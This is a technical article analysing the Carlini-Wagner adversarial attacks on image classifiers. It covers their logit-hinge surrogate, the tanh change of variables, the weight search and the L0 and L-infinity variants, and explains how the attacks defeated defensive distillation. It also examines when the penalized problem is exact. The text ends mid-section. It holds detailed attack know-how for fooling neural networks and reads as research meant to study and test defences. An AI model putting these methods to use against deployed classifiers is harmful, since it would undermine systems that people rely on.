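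The most informative comparison is between $f_2$ and $f_6$, which apply the same hinge to probabilities and to logits, respectively. With a random target, switching to logits raised the success rate from 44% to 100%. Carlini and Wagner found that the target's logit changes almost linearly along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example, with a correlation above 0.9 on both digits and small colour images. The target's probability $F_t$ therefore follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start. With two classes and a target that trails by 14 logits, the slope of $F_t$ with respect to the margin is about 0.0000008 at the original image and 0.25 at the boundary, roughly 300,000 times as large. A weight on $f$ big enough to move the image at all is then far too big near the boundary, where the distance term has little effect and gradient descent moves in whatever direction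 lowers $f$ fastest. For $f_4$, the weights found by the search averaged a million.

Carlini and Wagner give the same explanation for $f_1$, the cross-entropy, but it doesn't fit. The slope of $-\log F_t$ with respect to the target's logit is $F_t - 1$, which is close to −1 when that logit is far below the largest, so $f_1$ is steep where $F_t$ is flat. A better explanation is that cross-entropy keeps falling after the attack succeeds, as the network grows more confident in the wrong answer, so minimizing it keeps moving the image away from the original. Carlini and Wagner make this point in an earlier draft of the paper, where they write that gradient descent ends at "very strong, but very distant, adversarial examples".

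The printed formulas leave some doubt about what the experiment compared. Minimizing $f_1$ as written would raise the cross-entropy for the target class, and the logarithm in $f_5$ is undefined because $2F_t - 2$ is never positive. If $f_1$ should have the opposite sign and $f_5$ should be $-\log(2F_t)$, the two differ only by a constant, and gradient descent would take the same steps on both at any given weight. Yet their average distances were 4.35 for $f_1$ and 3.58 for $f_5$. The case for the logit hinge rests mainly on the comparison with $f_2$, $f_3$ and $f_4$, so it doesn't depend on resolving this discrepancy.

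The hinge $f_6$ is also zero once the target class is ahead, so only the distance term still acts on the image, pulling it back towards the original. In the linear example, with squared L2 distance, every weight of 0.16 or more puts the minimizer at exactly 0.4, whereas with cross-entropy only one weight does.

### Keeping the pixels between 0 and 1

L-BFGS has a version with the box constraint built in, but most gradient methods don't. Carlini and Wagner tried three ways to add it.

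Projected gradient descent projects the image onto the box after every step. This can work poorly with optimizers that use momentum, because the projection changes the image without updating the momentum.

Clipped gradient descent lets the variables take any value and clips them inside the surrogate, replacing $f(x+\delta)$ with $f(\min(\max(x+\delta, 0), 1))$. The optimizer can then get stuck. If a pixel's variable reaches 1.3, the clipped value is 1, and small changes to the variable don't change $f$. The surrogate's gradient for that pixel is therefore zero, even when a darker pixel would be better.

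The third way is a change of variables. The attack optimizes a new variable $w_i$ for each pixel and sets

$$x_i + \delta_i = \tfrac12\big(\tanh(w_i) + 1\big).$$

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the pixel lies between 0 and 1 whatever the value of $w_i$. For example, $w_i$ values of 0, 1 and 3 give pixel values of 0.5, 0.88 and 0.998. This removes the need for a separate constraint on pixel values, so any unconstrained optimizer can be used.

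However, pixels near their limits change slowly as $w_i$ changes. The slope of the pixel value with respect to $w_i$ is 0.5 at $w_i = 0$ but only 0.005 at $w_i = 3$, and a completely black or white pixel would need an infinite $w_i$. Implementations avoid the infinite value by moving such pixels very slightly inside the range before the attack starts.

With $f_6$ and a random target, projection gave the closest adversarial examples, at an average distance of 3.41, compared with 3.47 for tanh and 4.11 for clipping. Carlini and Wagner still used tanh in their L2 attack. The choice among these three methods matters less than the choice of surrogate, at least among the surrogates that work.

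Carlini and Wagner chose the Adam optimizer, which keeps running averages of each variable's gradient and squared gradient and uses them to set a separate step size for each variable. Standard gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found adversarial examples of the same quality but took longer. They ran Adam for 10,000 steps, although on 92% of runs it came within 5% of its final value in the first 1,000.

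### The complete L2 attack

With these pieces in place, the L2 attack solves

$$\text{minimize over } w: \quad \big\|\tfrac12(\tanh(w)+1) - x\big\|_2^2 + c \cdot f\big(\tfrac12(\tanh(w)+1)\big),$$

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big).$$

The new parameter $\kappa$ sets how confidently the network must give the wrong answer. With $\kappa = 0$, the surrogate is the hinge $f_6$, and the attack stops at the boundary. With a larger value, the surrogate keeps falling until the target class leads by $\kappa$ logits. In the linear example, raising $\kappa$ from 0 to 1 increases the solution's distance from 0.4 to 0.6. Carlini and Wagner used $\kappa = 0$ to measure minimum distances, and larger values to make examples that also fool a second network.

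The listing below follows the search over $c$ as Carlini (2016), in *l2_attack.py*, implemented it:

```
start ← the w that reproduces x (pixels moved just inside 0 and 1)
c ← 0.001;  lower ← 0;  upper ← none;  best ← none

repeat 9 times:
    w ← start;  reset Adam;  success ← false
    repeat 10,000 times:
        x' ← (tanh(w) + 1) / 2
        if class t wins at x' even after subtracting kappa from its logit:
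            success ← true
            if x' is closer to x than best is:  best ← x'
        take one Adam step on w to reduce
            squared L2 distance(x', x) + c · f(x')
    if success:  upper ← c
    else:        lower ← c
    if upper is none:  c ← 10 · c
    else:              c ← (lower + upper) / 2

return best
```

The search multiplies $c$ by ten until an attack succeeds, then repeatedly halves the interval between the largest weight that failed and the smallest that worked. In the linear example, where the critical weight is 0.16, the nine weights would be 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1, 0.55, 0.325, 0.213, 0.156 and 0.184. If every inner run converged exactly, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.156 would fail and the rest would succeed.

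The attack keeps the closest successful image from any step at any weight, not just the image at the end of each run. If a run crosses the boundary and then drifts further from the original image, the attack can still use the image from when it crossed. This makes the result less sensitive to a poor choice of $c$, although the search still makes the attack take nine times as much computation.

Gradient descent can also settle in a poor local minimum at every weight. Carlini and Wagner describe reducing this risk by running the attack from several random starting points in a ball around the original image. The ball's radius is the distance of the best adversarial example found so far. In their earlier draft, they report that these restarts reduced the average distance by 12%. The released code omits the restarts and begins each run at the original image.

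The attack then rounds each pixel value to a whole number from 0 to 255, as an image file requires. Rounding can undo a very small change. When it does, the attack adjusts one pixel value at a time until the image fools the network again. This always worked in the 2016 experiments. Earlier work had mostly ignored the problem, which rarely matters for changes as large as 10% of the pixel range.

### The L-infinity and L0 attacks

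Gradient descent works poorly on the penalized problem when the L-infinity distance replaces the squared L2 distance, because the gradient of the L-infinity distance involves only the pixel that has changed most. Suppose one pixel has changed by 0.5 and another by 0.499. The next step reduces the first change and may increase the second to 0.501, and the step after that does the reverse. Gradient descent can alternate like this indefinitely without reducing the distance.

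Carlini and Wagner replaced the distance with a penalty on every change above a threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{minimize } c \cdot f(x+\delta) + \sum_i \big(|\delta_i| - \tau\big)^+.$$

Their formula omits the absolute value, which it needs for pixels that get darker. All the large changes now shrink together, and changes below the threshold add nothing to the penalty. The threshold $\tau$ starts at 1, which allows any change. Whenever the attack finds an adversarial example with every change below $\tau$, it multiplies $\tau$ by 0.9 and continues from that image. It stops when it can no longer find one. Eighteen reductions bring $\tau$ to 0.15, close to the average distance the attack reached on digits. The attack finds $c$ by starting with a very low value and doubling it until the attack succeeds.

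The L0 distance gives no useful gradient, so the L0 attack uses the L2 attack as a subroutine. It first runs the L2 attack with every pixel free to change. It then estimates how much each pixel contributed to lowering the surrogate by multiplying the pixel's change by the surrogate's gradient at that pixel. The pixel that contributed least is permanently restored to its original value. The attack repeats these steps with the remaining pixels until the L2 attack fails.

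In the linear example, the L2 solution changes the two pixels by 0.24 and 0.32. Their contributions are 3 × 0.24 = 0.72 and 4 × 0.32 = 1.28, so the attack freezes the first pixel. Changing the second pixel by 0.5 is still enough to fool the classifier. Freezing it too would leave nothing to change, so the attack stops at one pixel. When Carlini and Wagner instead froze the pixel with the smallest change, ignoring the gradient, the L0 distances in their tests were 1.5 times as high. Because the attack never releases a frozen pixel, it can end with a set of pixels it can't reduce, even though a different, smaller set would work.

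To save time, each round starts from the previous round's solution. The weight starts at 0.0001 and doubles after each failure, and the attack stops if the weight exceeds $10^{10}$.

### How close the new attacks came

Carlini and Wagner's earlier draft compares the two penalty methods directly, with a random target for each image. These are the mean L2 distances and success rates from 2016:

| Images | L-BFGS attack | Carlini-Wagner L2 attack |
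|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 3.24 (100%) | 1.51 (100%) |
| Small colour images (CIFAR-10) | 3.13 (83%) | 0.31 (100%) |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 0.80 (82%) | 0.37 (100%) |

Both attacks minimize a distance plus a surrogate, so the gap between their results comes from the choice of surrogate, the optimizer and the search. The table doesn't show how much each contributes, but it does show that a penalty method can end up far above the true minimum. On the small colour images, the L-BFGS attack overestimated the smallest distance by at least a factor of ten on average, if the easier cases it succeeded on were typical.

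In the final version of the paper, the L2 attack also beat DeepFool, which uses repeated linear approximation. Its average distance to the nearest wrong class was 1.36 on digits, against DeepFool's 2.11, and 0.17 on small colour images, against 0.85. The L0 attack changed an average of 16 pixels to reach a random target on digits, while the best earlier attack changed 45.

The L-infinity attack had a much smaller advantage. The main alternative was the iterative gradient sign method, which takes small steps that lower the target's loss and clips the total change to a fixed budget. Carlini and Wagner ran it at many budgets and kept the smallest that worked. On digits with a random target, its average distortion was 0.19, against 0.16 for their own attack. On small colour images with the easiest target, it beat their attack, 0.0078 to 0.0092, although they describe the new attacks in their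 abstract as "never worse" than earlier ones. So in 2016 a simple method with a hard limit on the distance was already competitive with a carefully tuned penalty.

### Defensive distillation

The attack became well known for its success against defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues had proposed in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). This defence uses a softmax with a temperature $T$, which divides every logit by $T$ before computing the probabilities. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. The defender trains a first network at a high temperature, records the probabilities it gives for each training image, and trains a second network with the same architecture to reproduce them at the same temperature. The second network classifies new images at $T = 1$.

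In tests by Papernot and colleagues, their defence cut the attack success rate from 95% to 0.5% on digits and from 87.89% to 5.11% on small colour images. Both results came from a single attack, which changes a few pixels by a large amount, up to a limit of 112 pixels. The defence also shrank the gradients that such an attack relies on, by factors of up to $10^{30}$.

Carlini and Wagner traced the effect to the size of the logits. A network trained with its logits divided by a temperature of 100 learns to make them about 100 times larger. In their experiment, the average sum of the absolute logits rose from 5.8 to 482. Setting the temperature back to 1 removes the division, but the logits stay large. If the correct class's logit is 1,000 higher than the others, every other class has a probability of about $e^{-1000}$, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds anything below about $e^{-103}$ to zero. The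 gradient also becomes zero, so an attack that uses the probabilities can't move from its starting point.

The L-BFGS attack failed because its surrogate had stopped providing a gradient. It worked again when Carlini and Wagner gave it their logit-based surrogate, and they describe dividing the logits by $T$ as another fix. The failure therefore wasn't caused by the optimizer, the penalty or the network being hard to fool.

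The hinge on the logits doesn't have this problem, which is why the new attacks could succeed on every image. The table gives the average distances for random targets, with distillation at $T = 100$:

| Attack | Digits, undistilled | Digits, distilled | Colour images, undistilled | Colour images, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
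| L-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation added almost no value, which is fair for digits, where the distances grew by 12% to 25%. On colour images, the L2 and L-infinity distances grew by about 80%, more than the paper's wording suggests. But a pixel change of 0.023 is only about 6 of the 255 brightness levels.

They also varied the temperature from 1 to 100 on digits. The older attack's success rate fell steadily as the temperature rose, just as Papernot and colleagues had reported. With the new L2 attack, the correlation between temperature and average distance was close to zero (−0.05).

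*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) had broken the defence without a penalty method in July 2016. It modified the older attack, mainly by shrinking the inputs to the softmax. The modified attack reached its target on 96.4% of digit images while changing an average of 4.7% of the pixels, or about 37 of 784. The penalty attacks gave a better estimate of how close the nearest adversarial examples were.

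An attacker with no usable gradient from the distilled network could still fool it by attacking an ordinary network and reusing the adversarial examples. $\kappa$ matters here because examples that barely cross one network's boundary often fail on another. Between two ordinary digit networks, each trained on half of the data, the share of examples that carried over rose steadily with $\kappa$ and came close to 100% at about $\kappa = 20$. Reaching that level required $\kappa = 40$ when the second network was distilled. Carlini and Wagner recommended that anyone proposing a defence test it with both a strong direct attack and high-confidence examples from an undefended network.

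*Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) accepted that attackers could evade the original defence and proposed a variant. By 2018, researchers routinely tested defences against iterative optimization attacks, including Carlini and Wagner's. That year, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* found that many newer defences also only appeared to resist such attacks, and for a shared reason, which was that their gradients were no longer useful to an attacker. A logit-based surrogate avoids the rounding problem in distillation, but any penalty method that uses gradient descent still needs a gradient that leads towards the boundary.

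## Does the penalized problem have the same solution as the original?

Szegedy and colleagues say the penalty method is exact only for convex losses. Carlini and Wagner say the penalized and original problems are equivalent, without requiring convexity, because some $c > 0$ makes their optimal solutions match. Neither paper proves its claim. The penalty method is not exact for every convex loss, and it is exact for some non-convex ones. Carlini and Wagner's claim is true for the surrogate they chose, but false in general for several others they tested.

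Whether the two problems have the same solution depends largely on how the surrogate behaves once the attack has succeeded. A signed surrogate, such as the margin itself, keeps decreasing below zero as the image moves further past the boundary, whereas the hinge stays at zero.

Let $D$ be the true minimum distance, and let the penalized minimizer be the global minimizer of the penalized problem at a given weight. Whether gradient descent finds it is a separate question. In most examples below, the image can change in only one direction, by a distance $d \ge 0$.

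### Convex problems and the Lagrange multiplier

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), a paper arguing against fixed penalties in deep learning, states the standard result for convex problems. If the objective and the constraint function are convex and differentiable, and a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ exists at the solution of the constrained problem, then that solution also minimizes the weighted sum with $c = \lambda$. If the objective is strictly convex, as squared L2 distance is, that solution is the only minimizer of the weighted sum.

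At the solution, the multiplier makes the gradients of the two terms cancel, so their weighted sum has zero gradient. A convex function has a global minimum wherever its gradient is zero.

In the linear classifier from the worked example, the margin is $2 - (3a + 4b)$ and the nearest adversarial change is (0.24, 0.32). At that point, the gradient of the squared distance is (0.48, 0.64) and the gradient of the margin is $(-3, -4)$. Adding $c$ times the second gradient to the first gives zero when $c = 0.16$, so the multiplier is 0.16. The multiplier is also the rate at which the smallest squared distance falls as the constraint is relaxed. If the attacker only had to bring the margin down to a small value $u$, the smallest squared distance would be $(2-u)^2/25$, which falls at a rate of 0.16 per unit of $u$ at $u = 0$.

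With the signed margin, no other weight works. Halving $c$ to 0.08 halves the distance to 0.2, and the attack fails. Doubling $c$ to 0.32 doubles the distance to 0.8. If the objective uses plain distance instead of squared distance, even the correct weight doesn't single out the solution. For a step of length $s$ in the best direction, the objective is then $s + c(2 - 5s)$. At the correct weight of 0.2, this equals 0.4 for every $s$, so every point along that direction is a minimizer.

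Szegedy and colleagues used cross-entropy, which with two classes also has exactly one correct weight, as the linear example showed. If the margin is $10(1-d)$, so that the boundary is at $d = 1$, their penalized problem is

$$\text{minimize } c\,d + \log\big(1 + e^{10(1-d)}\big),$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives $d = 1 - \tfrac{1}{10}\log\frac{c}{10-c}$. At $c = 5$ the minimizer is exactly 1. At $c = 1$ it is 1.22, which is 22% too far, and at $c = 7$ it is 0.92, which doesn't fool the classifier. A line search can get as close to 5 as it likes, so for two classes and a convex loss the claim by Szegedy and colleagues holds.

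With more than two classes it can fail, even for a linear classifier. Suppose the target class trails the true class by $1 - a$ logits and leads a third class by $b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the changes to two pixels. The nearest image with the target label has $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, at a distance of 1. The cross-entropy for the target is

$$\log\big(1 + e^{1-a} + e^{-b}\big).$$

This is convex, but it falls when $b$ rises, even though raising $b$ doesn't help the target overtake the true class. Every penalized minimizer other than the original image therefore changes both pixels. Across all weights, the closest one that succeeds is (1, 0.57), at a distance of 1.15. The method misses the minimum because no cutoff on cross-entropy picks out exactly the images with the target label. The targeted margin, $\max(1-a, -b)$, does have such a cutoff, and with squared distance a weight of 2 gives exactly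 (1, 0). The linear digit classifiers that Szegedy and colleagues tested had ten classes, so the method wasn't guaranteed to find the minimum even for those.

### Solutions that a weighted sum cannot reach

If the problem isn't convex, there may be no correct weight. For example, suppose the margin is $1 - d$ up to $d = 1.1$, where it reaches −0.1. It stays there until $d = 2$, falls in a straight line to −5.1 at $d = 3$, and is flat after that. The attack first succeeds at $d = 1$, so $D = 1$. A ReLU network can have this margin, because *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that ReLU networks can represent every continuous function made of finitely many linear pieces.

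No weight $c$ makes the penalized objective $d^2 + c\,m(d)$ smallest at the true distance, $d = 1$. For small $c$ the minimizer is $d = c/2$, where the objective is $c - c^2/4$. The main competitor is $d = 3$, where the objective is $9 - 5.1c$. The two values are equal at about $c = 1.58$. Below that weight the minimizer is at most 0.79, and the attack fails. Above it the minimizer is 3, three times the true distance. The point $d = c/2$ reaches 1 only when $c = 2$, and at that weight the objective is lower at $d = 3$ (−1.2) than at $d = 1$ (1).

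The reason can be seen on the trade-off curve, which plots, for every margin $u$, the smallest squared distance at which the attack can bring the margin down to $u$. For a given weight $c$, points with the same penalized objective lie on a straight line of slope $-c$, and minimizing the objective means sliding that line down until it just touches the curve. The line can touch the curve only at points on the curve's convex envelope, the highest convex curve that never rises above it. If the trade-off curve lies above its envelope at $u = 0$, no weight gives the constrained solution, as Ramirez and colleagues point out. In the example, the line with slope −1.58 touches the curve at $d = 0.79$ and $d = 3$ and passes below the curve between them.

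The height at which it passes $u = 0$ is a lower bound on $D^2$, whatever the weight. At the true solution the margin is zero or less, so the penalized objective there is at most $D^2$, and its minimum over all images can't be higher. *Lagrangian Duality for Constrained Deep Learning* (Fioretto, Tran and colleagues, 2020) describes the general technique, called Lagrangian relaxation. Choosing the weight that gives the highest bound is the Lagrangian dual problem, and the difference between that bound and the true minimum is the duality gap. In the example, the best bound is 0.955 and the true squared distance is 1. The gap is less than 5%, but the images at that weight are at distances of 0.79 and 3, so a small duality gap doesn't guarantee a good adversarial example.

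Ramirez and colleagues give an even simpler case, adapted from a blog post by Degrave and Korshunova. Minimize $\cos x$ subject to $\sin x \le \epsilon$, with $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$. Since $\cos x$ falls as $x$ rises, the answer is the largest allowed value, which is $\pi/6$, or about 0.52, when $\epsilon = 0.5$. But $\cos x + c \sin x$ is concave, so its minimum is always at an end of the interval. For $c < 1$ the minimizer is $\pi/2$, which violates the constraint, and for $c > 1$ it is 0, which satisfies it with far more room than necessary. A multiplier does exist here, and at $\epsilon = 0.5$ it is about 0.58. Using it as the weight turns the objective into

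$$\frac{\cos(x - \pi/6)}{\cos(\pi/6)},$$

which has its *maximum* at the constrained solution.

Cross-entropy and softplus are also signed surrogates, but they are less prone to this failure. With two classes, either can fall by at most $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ after the image crosses the boundary, so the attack gains less by going further. In the one-dimensional example with $D = 1$, replacing the margin with its softplus gives the correct answer at $c = 4$. The failure returns if the margin falls more slowly before the boundary, because the attack then needs a larger weight to reach the boundary, and that weight also increases the reward for overshooting. For example, if the margin is $0.5(1-d)$ up to $d = 1.1$ and then drops to −5 at $d = 1.5$, stopping at $d = 1$ requires $c = 8$, but at that weight $d = 1.5$ has a much lower objective.

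### Cutting the penalty off at zero

The hinge removes the reward for overshooting. For the example with the jump to 3, the penalized minimizers are:

| Weight $c$ | Signed margin | Hinge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 (fails) | 0.5 (fails) |
| 1.5 | 0.75 (fails) | 0.75 (fails) |
| 1.6 | 3 | 0.8 (fails) |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 |

With the hinge penalty, every weight of 2 or more gives the true answer. Fioretto and colleagues list both forms of penalty and use one symbol for both, which suits their purpose, but for a non-convex problem the choice of penalty can determine whether any weight gives the true answer.

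The general condition is easy to derive. The penalized problem has the right minimum value if no image scores below $D^2$, that is, if

$$\|\delta\|^2 + c\,\max(m(\delta), 0) \ge D^2$$

for every allowed change $\delta$. Changes of size $D$ or more satisfy this automatically. A smaller change can't have fooled the classifier, since $D$ is the minimum, so its margin is positive. Rearranging gives

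$$c \;\ge\; c^* = \sup_{\|\delta\| < D} \frac{D^2 - \|\delta\|^2}{m(\delta)}.$$

The numerator is how far an image's squared distance falls below that of the original problem's solution, and the denominator is the margin still to be removed. The weight has to be large enough that this reduction in squared distance never exceeds the penalty on the remaining margin. For the example above, the ratio is $(1-d^2)/(1-d) = 1 + d$, which approaches 2 at the boundary.

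A penalty for which such a finite weight exists is called an exact penalty. Jiao, Phạm and Nguyen (2025), in *Exact penalty functions in optimization with unbounded constraint sets*, prove the condition for any objective and any non-negative penalty that is zero exactly where the constraint holds, without assuming convexity or even continuity. Their theorem also shows that the two problems have the same set of solutions for every weight above $c^*$. At $c^*$ itself, an image that violates the constraint can also minimize the penalized objective.

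The same cutoff fixes the cosine example. Penalizing $\max(\sin x - 0.5,\, 0)$ gives the correct answer for every weight above $\sqrt 3$ (about 1.73), which is three times the Lagrange multiplier. The weight has to be this large because it must rule out distant violations as well, whereas the multiplier only describes the trade-off right next to the solution. Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt methods that penalize only the violation, so their criticism applies to signed surrogates but not to the Carlini-Wagner hinge.

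Of the seven surrogates that Carlini and Wagner compared, $f_2$, $f_4$ and $f_6$ stop decreasing at zero. But $f_4$ reaches zero only when the target class has a probability of at least one half. With ten classes, the target can be the most probable class at a much lower probability, so $f_4$ can be an exact penalty for a stricter problem, whose nearest solution is further away.

### When is the required weight finite?

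For any ReLU network, if some image in the box fools the network, then the hinge penalty on the logits has a finite weight $c$ at which the penalized problem has the same solutions as the original. The first step in showing this is to restate the condition on $c$ in terms of how quickly the margin grows as an image moves away from those that fool the network.

Let $s(\delta)$ be the distance from a change $\delta$ to the nearest successful change. Going from the original image to $\delta$ and on to that successful change covers a distance of at least $D$, so $D - \|\delta\| \le s(\delta)$. For $\|\delta\| < D$ this gives

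$$D^2 - \|\delta\|^2 = (D - \|\delta\|)(D + \|\delta\|) \le 2D\,s(\delta).$$

If the margin is always at least $\tau\, s(\delta)$ for some $\tau > 0$, a weight of $2D/\tau$ is enough. Such an inequality is called an error bound. For the linear classifier, $\tau = 5$ and $D = 0.4$, so the formula gives 0.16, which is exactly the critical weight.

We still need to find $\tau$. The margin of a ReLU network is linear on each of finitely many flat-sided pieces of the box. We cut these pieces again along the surface where the margin is zero, so that no piece has both positive and negative margins. Let $\mu$ be the smallest positive margin at any corner of any piece, and let $R$ be the greatest distance between two points in the box. Every image in a piece is a weighted average of that piece's corners, and because the margin is linear there, the image's margin is the same weighted average of the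 corners' margins.

If an image has a positive margin $m$ and its piece has a corner where the margin is zero, the corners with positive margins hold at most $m/\mu$ of the total weight. Moving that weight to the zero corner produces a successful image at most $R\,m/\mu$ away. If every corner has a positive margin, then $m \ge \mu$, and since no successful image is further away than $R$, the same bound holds. So $\tau = \mu/R$ works, and a penalty weight of $2DR/\mu$ is enough.

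Building on a theorem by Hoffman about systems of linear inequalities, Dolgopolik (2022), in *Nonlocal error bounds for piecewise affine functions*, proves the general result that any function made of finitely many linear pieces has an error bound on any bounded set if the function is zero or negative somewhere. Since Carlini and Wagner's digit and colour-image networks used only ReLUs, max-pooling and linear layers before the softmax, their equivalence claim was correct for $f_6$ on those networks.

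This result has limited practical use because the bound can be enormous. For digit images $R$ is 28, and a large network has so many corners that the smallest positive margin among them may be tiny. Evaluating the formula also requires knowing $D$, which the attack is meant to find.

Similar arguments work for other distances. If the distance is L1, L2 or L-infinity instead of squared L2, and $\tau$ is measured in the same norm, a weight of $1/\tau$ is enough. For L0, the network doesn't have to be piecewise linear. An image closer than $D$ differs from the original in at most $D - 1$ pixels. The set of such images is closed and bounded and contains no successful image, so a continuous margin has a positive minimum on it.

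Networks with smooth activation functions need an extra condition. Suppose the margin is $(1-d)^2$ up to the boundary at $d = 1$ and zero afterwards. The penalized objective is then $d^2 + c(1-d)^2$ up to the boundary, and its minimizer is

$$d = \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

A weight of 9 puts the minimizer at 0.9, and a weight of 99 puts it at 0.99. The minimizer approaches the boundary but never reaches it, so the attack fails at every weight. The ratio in the exactness condition is $(1+d)/(1-d)$, which grows without limit as $d$ approaches 1. This problem is convex, so convexity alone doesn't guarantee a correct weight. Ramirez and colleagues exclude this case from their result by assuming that a multiplier exists.

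The problem is that the margin flattens out just as it reaches zero. Dolgopolik (2018), in *A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions*, explains why a smooth penalty is generally not exact. A penalty is never negative, so it is at its minimum wherever it equals zero. If it is smooth, its gradient there is also zero and can't offset the gradient of the distance term. An exact penalty normally needs a kink at the boundary, and the hinge has one as long as the margin crosses zero at a positive slope. Squaring the hinge removes the kink. In the linear example, the squared hinge gives a distance of 0.385 at a weight of 1 and 0.398 at a weight of 10, and it doesn't reach 0.4 at any finite weight.

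For a smooth margin, a theorem of Jiao and colleagues implies that the hinge has an exact weight if the margin's gradient is nonzero at every nearest adversarial example and none of these examples lies on the edge of the box. They also show that in the flat case, raising the penalty to some power between 0 and 1 restores exactness for functions defined piecewise by polynomial equations and inequalities. For example, the square root of $(1-d)^2$ is $1-d$, for which every weight of 2 or more works. But if the margin already crosses the boundary at a slope, taking its root makes the gradient grow without limit as the margin approaches zero, which is awkward for gradient descent.

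### What the search over weights would find

*PDPGD* (Matyasko and Chau, 2021) describes the Carlini-Wagner binary search as a search for the optimal dual variable, the weight that solves the Lagrangian dual problem. That would be accurate if each run found the global minimum. Let $q(c)$ be the minimum of the penalized objective at weight $c$. This function is concave, and where it is differentiable, its slope is the surrogate's value at the minimizer. If the surrogate is a signed margin, $q$ is rising when the attack fails and falling when it overshoots. Raising $c$ after a failure and lowering it after a success is then bisection for the maximum of $q$.

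Even so, the dual problem and the attack give different outputs. In the example with the jump to 3, both would settle on a weight of about 1.58. The dual problem gives a lower bound of 0.977 on the minimum distance, which is just below the true value. If the attack keeps only the final image of each run, it returns an image at a distance of 3, far above the true minimum.

With the hinge, an ideal search would be much simpler. The surrogate is never negative, so $q$ rises until it reaches $D^2$ at $c^*$ and then stays level. If the global minimizer at some weight fools the classifier, its penalty is zero, so its squared distance equals the objective, which can't exceed $D^2$. It is therefore a nearest adversarial example. An attacker would only have to double $c$ until the attack worked, and lowering it again wouldn't find a closer example.

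Real attacks do lower the weight $c$ again, because gradient descent doesn't reliably find the global minimum and the weight affects where the descent ends up. Carlini and Wagner's 2016 plot for $f_6$ on digits shows the attack becoming less effective once $c$ exceeds about 1, although it still always succeeds. If the optimizer were finding global minima, a larger $c$ could not have made the result worse.

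A local minimum also removes the guarantee of a lower bound. The value of $q$ is a bound because it is the smallest value of the objective over all images, but gradient descent can end at a value higher than $D^2$. Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020) warn in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* that proper dual optimization may be intractable or unstable on non-convex problems. On the cosine problem, Ramirez and colleagues report that the simplest method, which updates $x$ and the multiplier by gradient steps, doesn't converge unless the multiplier's updates are damped.

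### Exact weights and local minima

An exact weight can exist, and the attacker can even know it, without the attack getting anywhere. Suppose the margin is

$$m(d) = 1 - 2\max(0,\; d - 0.5),$$

which a network with a single ReLU can compute. It stays at 1 until $d = 0.5$ and then falls in a straight line, reaching zero at $d = 1$. For $d$ up to 0.5 the ratio in the exactness condition is $1 - d^2$, and from there to the boundary it is $(1+d)/2$. Neither exceeds 1, so every weight above 1 is exact. At exactly 1, the original image ties with the true solution.

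Gradient descent on $d^2 + c\max(m(d), 0)$ starts at $d = 0$ and never moves. The gradient of the margin is zero there because the ReLU is inactive, and the gradient of the squared distance is also zero. Raising $c$ doesn't help, because it only multiplies a zero gradient. A run that started anywhere between 0.5 and 1 would converge directly to the correct solution. Carlini and Wagner's random restarts wouldn't provide such a start, because they take their radius from an adversarial example that the attack has already found.

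Suppose the penalty is 1 if the attack fails and 0 if it succeeds. The ratio in the exactness condition is then $D^2 - \|\delta\|^2$, so every weight above $D^2$ is exact. Matyasko and Chau start from a Lagrangian of this type and let the weight go to infinity, but a finite weight is enough. A digit image has 784 pixels, none of which can change by more than 1, so $D^2$ is at most 784. A weight of 785 is therefore exact for every classifier and every digit image that has an adversarial example. But this penalty is useless for gradient descent, for the same reason as the original label constraint.

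Carlini and Wagner's $f_2$ and $f_6$, the hinge on probabilities and the hinge on logits, are a less extreme case. Suppose there are $k$ classes and the largest class leads the target by $m$ logits. The largest class has a probability of at least $1/k$, so

$$f_2 = F_{\max}\,(1 - e^{-m}) \ge \frac{1 - e^{-m}}{k}.$$

If $M$ is the largest margin of any image closer than $D$, then $1 - e^{-m}$ is at least $m(1 - e^{-M})/M$ for each of these images. Multiplying an exact weight for $f_6$ by $kM/(1 - e^{-M})$ therefore gives an exact weight for $f_2$. This factor is about 140 for $k = 10$ classes and $M = 14$. Dolgopolik's 2018 paper contains the general principle behind this step: if a penalty is exact near a solution, so is any larger one.

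Both surrogates, then, have exact weights on a ReLU network, so the existence of a correct weight can't explain why $f_2$ often failed in the 2016 tests and $f_6$ never did. They differ in whether gradient descent can follow the surrogate from the original image to the boundary.

To fully justify the penalty attack, a correct weight must exist, the attacker must be able to find it, and the optimizer must then reach the global minimum. For the logit hinge on a ReLU network, a correct weight exists. Every larger weight is also correct, so an attacker with a perfect optimizer could find one by repeatedly doubling the weight. But neither Carlini and Wagner's equivalence claim nor the theory of exact penalties guarantees that the optimizer will reach the global minimum. An efficient method that does so for every network is unlikely to exist, because it would also solve the original problem, which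 is NP-hard under the L-infinity distance.

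## Why is the penalty weight hard to choose, and what does the search cost?

An attacker with a perfect optimizer could pick a huge weight and run the attack once. With gradient descent, the weight must be large enough for the attack to succeed but not so large that the adversarial example ends up far from the original image. The range of suitable weights differs between classifiers and between images, so the attack has to search for it.

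### The right weight depends on scale

In the linear example, where the margin is $2 - (3a + 4b)$, the hinge penalty with squared L2 distance needs a weight of at least 0.16. Multiplying all the logits by 10 changes no labels and leaves the nearest adversarial example 0.4 away, but the margin becomes $20 - (30a + 40b)$ and the minimum weight falls to 0.016. An attacker who used that weight on the original classifier would fail, because the image would move only 0.04.

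For any linear classifier whose margin is $m$ at the original image and has coefficients $w$, the critical weight (ignoring the box) is

$$c^* = \frac{2m}{\|w\|_2^2}.$$

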